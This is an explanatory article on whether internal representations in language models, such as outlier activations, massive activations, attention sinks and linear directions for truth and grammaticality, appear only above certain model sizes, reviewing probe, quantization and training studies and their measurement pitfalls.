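# Why some internal representations appear only in larger language models

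## Representations, scale and what counts as a threshold

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers. Some of these form patterns that people can interpret, and researchers have reported certain patterns only in large models. Examples include a direction that separates true statements from false ones and a handful of numbers with extremely large magnitudes. These reports may reflect a real difference between large and small models, or the measuring method may detect a pattern in a large model but miss the same pattern in a small one.

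A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Its parameters are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one long vector of activations, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as a code for the token, and a stack of layers then updates it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on how these models work, describes each layer as an attention part followed by a small network called an MLP. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into next-token probabilities.

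A model's width is the number of dimensions in its residual stream, and its depth is the number of layers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models for research. The smallest has a width of 512 and a depth of 6, and the largest has a width of 5,120 and a depth of 36.

An activation in a residual stream of width 512 is a point in 512-dimensional space. If there is a unit vector v in that space whose dot product with the activation x is high whenever the underlying text is French and low whenever it is English, the model has a linear representation of the feature "French". The vector v usually mixes all 512 coordinates, so the feature doesn't have to correspond to any single one. Some features need more than one direction. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) studies small transformers that predict the output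 of a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. These probabilities sum to one, so any two determine the third, and a linear map can approximately recover them from the final-layer activations. Directions matter because every layer takes its input by linear projection, so later layers can easily use any feature represented along a direction. Width limits how many directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

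Researchers find such directions with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations of a frozen model. They run labelled sentences through the model, record the residual stream x at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. The probe's score is its accuracy on held-out sentences, compared with a null baseline such as the accuracy after shuffling the labels. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a decoder of this type that recovered a token's abstract role, the A or the B in patterns like ABA and ABB, with more than 98% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data. Probes can also overstate or understate what a model represents.

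A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that reconstructs each activation vector from a few active units in a large dictionary. Each unit has its own direction. Researchers then read the texts that activate a unit and try to name what those texts have in common.

A causal intervention changes an activation mid-computation to see whether the output changes. For example, replacing an activation x with x − (x·v)v, where v is a unit vector, removes its component along v. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues switched off neurons that were active in all six languages studied. Performance fell disproportionately more than when they switched off neurons tied to a single language. Unlike a probe score alone, this kind of result is evidence about what information a model uses.

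### Four quantities called scale

Papers on large models use "scale" for at least four things: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times parameters times tokens for an ordinary transformer), and loss (the model's average prediction error after training). Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens, and the loss results from training. Below, "scale" means the number of parameters unless another quantity is named.

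An ability's threshold can depend on whether scale is measured in parameters or training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the sizes at which models first score clearly above guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, these sizes are 280 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold differs by a factor of four in parameters but is about the same in compute. The match is loose, because the two entries cover 26 and 30 of the exam's subjects.

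Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued for measuring the threshold by loss. They followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and some other tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, largely regardless of model size. But models with similar loss can still perform differently. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further training in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, with and without some English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests.

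Comparisons between models from different developers are harder to interpret because the models differ in more than size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM scored above chance at 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest better training data and a different encoding of digits as possible reasons, but say that checking every difference would be too expensive. Claims about internal structure have the same problem. Yang and colleagues, whose study produced the decoder for abstract roles, found attention heads that compute those roles in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, but no robust ones in four GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion. These results can't distinguish a size threshold between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters from a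 data threshold, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on different and far less data.

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia to remove most of these differences. They trained eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, with the same batch size, for about 300 billion tokens each. They then trained all eight sizes again on a version of the text with near-duplicates removed. For each of the 16 models, they published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If a structure appears in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but not in the 410-million one, a difference in the training text cannot be the reason.

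The family still has confounds. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises and loss falls as parameters increase, and the smallest model saw over 4,000 tokens per parameter while the largest saw about 25. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing a small model's final checkpoint with an early checkpoint of a large model that has the same loss. Learning rates also fall as size increases, and depth does not rise steadily. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. This complicates comparisons by size alone but helps researchers separate depth from width, because a structure that needs 20 layers should be present in the 410-million model and missing from the 1-billion model.

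The 70-million-parameter Pythia model has only 19 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so comparisons of model size depend on which parameters are counted. The largest Pythia model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total count, and about 600 times by the non-embedding count, which Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses. The original suite also has only one run per size on each dataset, so an unlucky run could be mistaken for an effect of scale. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, which brings the total to ten random seeds at each of five sizes.

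### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The question of thresholds first arose from models' behaviour. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored near zero until 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models until 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed at every size, and only PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, scored above chance. The reported thresholds range from that size down to 40 million parameters, where writing out intermediate steps began to help a fine-tuned LaMDA with eight-digit addition.

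The paper's claims were more careful than its reputation suggests. It warned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, and gave the example of instruction-following, which first appeared to need 68 billion parameters until another group achieved it with 11 billion. It also warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that second warning into a general explanation. Assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability p of getting a single token right is then exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. Now score the model on answers of L tokens and give credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the score is about p^L. A score that counts wrong tokens instead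 is about L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For an answer of 20 tokens the two behave like this:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, exact match climbs from about 12% to about 82%. From 0.70 to 0.80, exact match hardly moves, although the model has improved by a similar amount. A small test set exaggerates the effect. At 0.70 per token, a model answers roughly one question in 1,250 correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. Wide gaps between model sizes also make a smooth rise look like a step. The GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the last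 gap is a factor of 26.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to change, add or delete to reach the right answer, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotation had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. The paper acknowledges that errors are not really independent, and it explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

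Critics have questioned edit distance as a replacement for exact match. Berti and colleagues point out that for the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 is a single edit away but wrong by 7,000. Wu and Lo (2024) found in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely distinguished hard questions from easy ones and tracked exact match poorly. If a metric does not measure performance on the task, a smooth curve is weak evidence of smooth progress. Du and colleagues also report that the jump on MMLU remains when they replace accuracy with continuous scores such as the probability of the correct choice.

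The dispute has shifted since those two papers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task the runs fell into two clusters, success and failure, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. On this account a jump in a single run is real, but the size at which it happens depends partly on the random seed. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 public models and saw no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, since an average over thousands of models would look gradual even if each had jumped at a different size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell have argued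 that no accuracy curve can settle the matter, and that a claim of emergence needs an identified mechanism inside the model.

### From behaviour to internal structure

The metric problem remains when researchers look inside a model. To report that a structure "appears" at some size, a researcher computes a score and compares it with a cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the score grows with size s as a·log s + b and the structure counts as present when the score exceeds τ. The classification therefore changes from absent to present at one particular size, although nothing special happens there. For example, if a hypothetical probe's accuracy were 60% at 100 million parameters, 65% at 1 billion and 70% at 10 billion, a cut-off just under 65% would put the threshold at 1 billion parameters, and one just under 70% would put it at 10 billion.

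Farrugia-Roberts's experiment gives an example of a score without a cut-off. He trained 16 copies of a transformer with about 142,000 parameters for 10 million steps each and measured throughout how well a linear probe could recover the three probabilities. After a short initial phase, the probe's error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Scale here means training steps. The number of parameters never changed, so the result is not direct evidence about differences between large and small models. In one run of 100 million steps, however, the error rose again and then began to level off. He suggests that the network was settling on a representation close but not identical to the mathematically ideal one. A network trained for longer can therefore score worse on a probe for the ideal representation.

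The gaps between the model sizes tested also limit how precisely a parameter threshold can be located. Pythia has no models between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so a structure first detected at 6.9 billion could have its threshold anywhere in that range.

When a method finds a structure in a large model but not in a small one, the usual interpretation is that the small model lacks it. This is also the hardest interpretation to establish, because one method's failure to find the structure doesn't show that it is absent. The evidence is stronger when several different methods stay at the null baseline at every layer, even with plenty of data, and when the same methods find the structure in a model of the same size that was deliberately trained to have it. Researchers also have to specify what is absent. The input text determines the answers to many of the questions a probe is trained on,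 so a powerful enough nonlinear decoder might extract those answers from almost any model that preserves its input. The small model may still contain the information but not represent it linearly.

A representation may also seem absent from a smaller model because the method fails to detect it. Researchers can test for this by keeping the model fixed and changing the method, for example by using more labelled examples, another layer, another token position or a larger dictionary. If the threshold moves, the measurement was at least partly responsible for it. Sampling error alone can create an apparent threshold. With 200 test statements, half of them true, a probe at chance has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a real accuracy of 55% is hard to distinguish from guessing. With 2,000 statements, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and 55% is clearly distinguishable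 from chance.

A small model may also contain the structure without using it. A probe then succeeds at both sizes, but removing the direction changes only the large model's output. The threshold in that case is in the use of the feature, which a plot of probe accuracy would not show. A null result from an intervention is as open to doubt as a null result from a probe, because the researcher may have removed the wrong direction, or removed the right one at a layer after the model had already used it. A coarse output measure can also hide an effect. If it records only whether the model's top answer changed, an intervention that cuts the probability of that answer from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as no effect.

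## Outlier activations and the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's numbers so that each takes fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 16. Simple versions worked on language models with up to a few billion parameters but failed on larger ones. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause and found that a few dimensions, out of thousands, in the inputs to the attention and MLP layers had activations up to 20 times larger than the rest. They reported a "phase shift" between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers with such dimensions rose from 65% to 100% and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%.

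Such values ruin the rounding because the simplest 8-bit scheme takes the largest absolute value and divides it into 127 equal steps on each side of zero. Ordinary activations in these models lie between about −3.5 and 3.5, which gives steps of 0.03. A single value of 60 widens the steps to 0.47. That leaves only 15 levels for the ordinary values, and any value within 0.24 of zero is rounded to zero. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounded the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits. On a 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered perplexity from 16.5 to 12.45, the same as without quantization.

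They called the large dimensions outlier features. "Feature" here means a single coordinate of the activation vector, not a property of the text.

### The rule and the ten models

A dimension counted as an outlier if the same coordinate reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. The value 6 came from the quantization experiments, because keeping everything above it in 16 bits was enough to stop the damage. Dettmers and colleagues set the percentages so that their smallest model, described as having 125 million parameters, would show exactly one outlier. In their detailed results table, the model with one outlier is a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and that outlier only just meets the cut-offs. The 125-million-parameter model in the table has two outliers.

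| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers | Positions | Largest attention weight, with and without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 45%, 19% |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 45%, 19% |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 32%, 24% |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 41%, 18% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 41%, 25% |
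| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 39%, 15% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 45%, 13% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 55%, 10% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 35%, 13% |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 37%, 16% |

To learn whether the models used these dimensions, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero. Removing at most seven raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. They also measured the effect on attention, one layer at a time. The last column shows the average share of attention that goes to the most attended position, which falls in every model, including the smallest. So the models below the threshold also had outliers and used them. The outliers covered more layers and positions as model size increased. In small models they appeared in some layers for some sequences, and in the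 two largest they appeared everywhere.

EleutherAI trained the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, while Meta trained the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model with different software and different text. (The table's shares for GPT-J are 62% and 28%, a little lower than the 65% and 35% in the paper's text.) Within the Fairseq family, the share of layers goes from 64% at 1.3 billion parameters to 52% at 2.7 billion and 100% at 6.7 billion. The family has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so its threshold could be anywhere in that range. The data can't show that adding 0.7 billion parameters to any one model would have made a difference.

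Quantization also does not fail at exactly 6.7 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each row and column of the matrices, raised the Fairseq models' perplexity by 0.6 points at 2.7 billion parameters, 0.8 at 6.7 billion and 4.0 at 13 billion. The largest increase, 10 points, was at 125 million parameters.

### Replotting against perplexity

Dettmers and colleagues themselves doubted the parameter threshold. They plotted the same measurements against each model's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, and described the result as a smooth, exponential rise. They saw "nothing sudden about emergence" in this plot and thought the shift might be predictable from trends in smaller models. They concluded that perplexity matters more than size, since the amount and quality of training data also lower perplexity.

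This replotting is a useful test of any parameter threshold. If a structure depends on how well a model predicts text, models of different sizes but equal loss should have it to the same degree, and a sudden change between neighbouring model sizes may be due to a jump in training quality. The number of outlier dimensions is consistent with this dependence, since it never falls as perplexity improves. It can fall as parameters increase, because GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has two outlier dimensions, while the smaller Fairseq model with 1.3 billion has four.

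The share of layers with outliers fits a smooth curve less well, rising from 62% to 100% between GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter Fairseq model even though the two are close in both loss and size. Their loss per token differs by 0.04, about 4% of the range over all ten models, and their parameter counts differ by about 2% of the range on a logarithmic scale. The smooth curve in the paper is a spline drawn through ten points, and the underlying data still show a steep rise. C4 perplexity is also an imperfect common scale for the three model families because it depends on how closely a model's training text resembles web text.

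### Same size, different training

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment, which a collection of public models can't provide. At the company Cohere, they repeatedly trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch for up to 75,000 steps, keeping the architecture fixed and varying four training choices: weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero; dropout, which randomly switches off activations; gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update; and the 16-bit number format. They then quantized each model to 8 bits and compared its average score on eight tasks before and after.

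Models trained with strong weight decay (0.1) lost 0.09% of their performance when quantized, and those with weak weight decay (0.001) lost 1.36%. Gradient clipping eliminated the loss even when weight decay was weak, while heavier dropout made it slightly larger. Training in the older fp16 format led to larger losses than training in bf16, which covers a wider range of values at lower precision. The worst combination, fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01, lost 1.73%. The team then used the best settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout, bf16) to train models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest scored 77.31 on average before quantization and 77.39 after. Elsewhere the paper reports a loss of about a quarter of a percent, but either change is negligible. Meta's OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on three of the same tasks.

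This is good evidence that a model far larger than 6.7 billion parameters can still quantize easily, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in OPT. Several variants scored slightly higher after quantization, so differences of a few tenths of a percent are probably noise, and no variant lost close to 42%. The settings tested may be only part of the cause, or their effects may grow with longer training and larger model size.

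Under the 2022 criteria, none of the 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models had any outlier dimensions. After corresponding with the earlier team, Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the magnitude cut-off to 4.2, where their 410-million-parameter model showed exactly one. Their fully trained 6-billion-parameter model still showed none, though the worst fp16 variant showed six. A relative cut-off of four standard deviations above the mean gave 55 outlier dimensions at 410 million parameters and seven at 6 billion, the reverse of the original trend. Which models seemed to have outlier dimensions therefore depended on the cut-off, and none of the counts clearly tracked sensitivity to quantization.

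*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) measures outliers without a cut-off. For each dimension j, it computes the root-mean-square activation s_j over many inputs, and then the kurtosis, which is the mean of s_j⁴ divided by the square of the mean of s_j². The kurtosis equals 1 if all dimensions are equally active and approaches the width of the model if one dimension dominates. A conventionally trained model with 125 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the supposed threshold, had an average kurtosis of 25.6, and quantization damaged it severely, raising its perplexity from 16 to about 63.

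They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same 6 billion tokens. In the standard model, average kurtosis passed 600. In the other, they replaced the usual normalization layers, which rescale the activations before each attention and MLP layer, with smaller additions to the residual stream and a safeguard that keeps attention from collapsing onto single positions. Its kurtosis stayed below 10. Since the two models reached about the same loss, perplexity can't determine outliers either, though it may still predict them among models that share an architecture and a training recipe.

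Why normalization encourages outliers is only partly understood. One argument, from He and colleagues, uses an identity for the activations of n token positions in d dimensions, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1. The squared inner products between all pairs of positions add up to n²d times the kurtosis, plus the sum of the squared inner products between different dimensions. This total is about nd² if the positions have perpendicular vectors and n²d² if they are all identical, so it is large when a layer represents different tokens almost identically. High kurtosis can account for a large total, but the argument isn't a proof, because the inner products between dimensions could grow instead. In a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most similar token representations also had the highest kurtosis, over 1,000.

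The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also contributes to outliers. Adam, the standard choice, gives every parameter its own step size, which makes individual coordinates special. SOAP performs the same kind of update in a rotated coordinate system. Switching from Adam to SOAP cut the average kurtosis of a 125-million-parameter model from 61 to 5 and slightly improved its perplexity. The two teams disagree about dropout; removing it made outliers worse in the experiments by He and colleagues.

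### Massive activations and attention sinks

More recent work has focused on a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a single value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, on a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer qualify. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An outlier feature, by contrast, is a whole dimension that is large at many positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 rule for outlier features to Llama 2 and found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in the dimensions with massive activations.

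Setting the four numbers to zero in one layer made the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity infinite and lowered its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. The model depends on these numbers, but they work as constants and carry almost no information about the text.

Massive activations don't appear only above a certain model size either. Sun, Chen and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models that have them, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports them in Pythia with 410 million parameters. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found them in Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters but not in OLMo 2 with 7 billion. Zeroing them in the Llama model raised perplexity from 9 to over 6,000. Dependence on them doesn't grow steadily with size. In Google's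 Gemma 3 family, the models with 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters all have massive activations, but only the 4-billion model depends on them heavily. Zeroing them raised its perplexity from 6.9 to 172, compared with 9.8 to 10.2 at 1 billion and 5.49 to 5.52 at 12 billion.

Massive activations usually appear at the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two are connected in Llama and Qwen models. In an early MLP, a few output dimensions depend on the square of the input's component along one direction, so an input that lines up with this direction produces an enormous output. The first token nearly always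 lines up because it has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations begin in a single layer.

The residual stream then carries the large values forward until a late layer cancels them. Before each attention sublayer, normalization divides the vector by its length. A few very large entries therefore shrink all the others to almost nothing, so every token with massive activations becomes nearly the same vector. Attention heads can learn to recognize this vector and put their unneeded attention weight on those tokens.

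Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and changed one setting at a time to find out which parts of this are necessary. The sink ratio in this table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
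| The same, with input normalization only on attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8% | 42,365 |

Changing the normalization removes most of the massive activations but leaves the attention sinks. A gate that can reduce a head's output depending on the current input removes both without raising perplexity. The sinks probably substitute for such a gate. They also seem to help heads attend mainly to nearby text, since they largely vanish when the model trains only on positions far into a document.

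This is compatible with *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, where removing an MLP's contribution to the first token, and with it the massive activations, eliminated the sinks. That intervention was on trained models that had already learned to build their sinks from massive activations, whereas a model that never had large activations during training can learn another way to build them. Methods for preventing massive activations also do not always work across models. Sun, Chen and colleagues prevented them in GPT-2 by giving attention explicit, learned constants, but Owen and colleagues found that this fix fails in some other models unless it is combined with further changes.

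The 7-billion-parameter runs test a threshold more strictly than replotting against loss does. Within one family, size and loss change together, so a smooth curve against loss can't show which of them matters. In these runs, size is almost constant and perplexity stays between 9.8 and 10.4, yet the largest activation varies by a factor of 460. The lowest value, 92, is too small to count as massive under the 2024 definition. A threshold such as 6.7 billion parameters therefore applies to a particular family of models, with its architecture, training settings and detection rule. To attribute the threshold to size, researchers would have to train several sizes with the same recipe, then check that the threshold stays the same when they change the recipe.

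## What linear probes find as models grow

Massive activations stay nearly constant across input texts, whereas linear probes find directions along which activations vary with the text. Several research groups have fitted the same kind of probe to models of many sizes, and most of the published curves show the probe's score rising gradually with model size. If only large models represented a property, we would expect the score to stay at the null baseline up to some size and then rise. For one property, whether a prompt comes from a test, whether the score rises or falls with model size depends on how the researcher worded the prompts.

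### Early work on space, time and truth

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict spatial and temporal quantities from activations. To check whether the linear probe missed anything, they also trained a small neural network with 256 hidden units on the same activations. Its R², the share of variance it explains, was barely higher for any dataset or model. So when a linear probe scores low on one of their models, the model probably doesn't hold the information in a nonlinear form that such a small network could decode. The studies below report only linear probes. If their scores rise with model size, larger models could be representing more information, or representing the same information more linearly.

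Marks and Tegmark make the best-known claim about truth in *The Geometry of Truth*, which describes "emergent linear structure" in how large models represent true and false statements. They used a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe needs no training beyond calculating these averages, but its direction depends on which examples go into them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) notes that researchers build truth directions in the same way as the evaluation-awareness directions discussed below. Rewording the prompts can reverse the trend with model size for evaluation awareness. Noël did not run that experiment on truth, so the result is a reason to check any size threshold for truth but does not refute one.

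### Grammaticality in 25 models

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) applied mass-mean probes to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, drawn from five families (GPT-2, Llama 3, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3). For each sentence, they took the final hidden layer's activation vector at the closing punctuation mark. They subtracted the average vector for that mark so that differences between full stops and question marks could not help the probe. The probe's direction, θ, is the average vector for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones. The probe labels a new sentence with vector x grammatical when θ·x is positive.

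Li and Kim fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different samples. Probes fitted to shuffled labels provided the null baseline. They counted a probe as successful on a test set if its accuracy was significantly above this baseline and at least 5 percentage points higher on average. They chose the 5-point margin after fitting probes just before the error in a sentence, where there is nothing to detect. The accuracy of those probes differed from the baseline by −2.6 to 1.7 points.

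In the main experiment, the probes were fitted to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets that each cover one kind of error, such as the subject-verb disagreement in "These dogs likes to jump". Because the two collections have different origins, a probe could not succeed just by recognizing sentence templates. Probes on the smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 9 sets (13.4%), and probes on the largest, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 63 (94.0%). Probes on every other model succeeded on at least 27.

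The jump from 9 successful sets to 27 at the bottom of the range may be a product of the success rate's cut-off, which is applied to each of the 67 sets and can make a gradual gain look sudden. The overall rise in success rate is not a product of the cut-off, because average accuracy, which has no cut-off, also rises with model size, as does the accuracy of the successful probes alone. The models at the two ends of the range also belong to different families with different training data, so the contrast between 13.4% and 94.0% is not an effect of size alone.

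Li and Kim used the 40 BLiMP sets that mark the critical word, where the sentence becomes ungrammatical. They fitted a probe to each set and tested it on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. At the final token, the success rate ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14M to 94.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which the larger Qwen3-14B did not exceed. The number of parameters explained 51.5% of the variance between models at the critical word and 59.0% at the final token. The rest must come from other differences between the models, such as their training data, or from noise. One token before the critical word, no model showed a signal. Because the highest success rates are close to 100%, the test can't show whether the representation stops improving in the largest models or improves in ways the score can't measure.

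The direction is fairly general across grammatical phenomena. When Li and Kim excluded cases where the probe was fitted and tested on the same phenomenon, the success rate fell by only 4.1 points at the critical word and 2.2 at the final token. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, especially in small and mid-sized models. One change as models grow may be that a shared direction replaces separate directions for different kinds of error.

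Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe for grammaticality could be detecting low probability instead. To test this, Li and Kim reversed the usual relationship in the training data, drawing the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and the grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still did, except in the smallest models.

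Li and Kim tested whether the probes depended on plausibility by using sentences whose verbs have impossible subjects or objects. Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost an average of 1.1 points of accuracy on the implausible ones, and 90% of the successful probes remained successful. Grammaticality probes also succeeded on 11.2% of datasets about other properties, such as plausibility, truth and how easily a sentence can be imagined, compared with 55.9% of other grammaticality datasets. To remove this overlap, Li and Kim subtracted from θ its projection onto the direction for those other properties. This barely changed the results overall, but it again hurt accuracy most in small models, so the little that a probe finds in them is less specific to grammar. Subtracting the average direction of other grammaticality probes in the same way reduced the probes to chance, which shows that the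 method can remove a signal when it has the right direction.

The low scores in small models are harder to interpret. All 25 models, including the smallest, give the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability more often than chance, so they must have some of the relevant information. A small model might handle each kind of error locally without carrying a general signal to the end of the sentence, or it might carry one that is clearest in an earlier layer. Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

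### Semantic roles in models trained from scratch

A probe can also test whether a model represents who did what to whom. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four transformers on the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Excluding embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the smallest has 0.4 million parameters (2 layers, width 128) and the largest has 57 million (8 layers, width 768). Each model received a question such as "Who took a walk?" and a sentence containing the answer, and a linear probe on its final activations predicted where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

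The baseline is an untrained transformer with random weights and the same trainable probe. In both cases, the researchers also let the token embeddings change, because the models had never seen the separator token used to divide a question from a sentence. The retrained embeddings might therefore account for some of the probe's performance, so in a stricter version, Griffiths and Musolesi froze every embedding except the separator's.

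| Parameters without embeddings | Untrained model | Trained and frozen model | Fully fine-tuned model | Gain over untrained model, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4M | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.2M | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | +0.5 |
| 18.9M | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | +2.7 |
| 56.7M | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | +3.6 |

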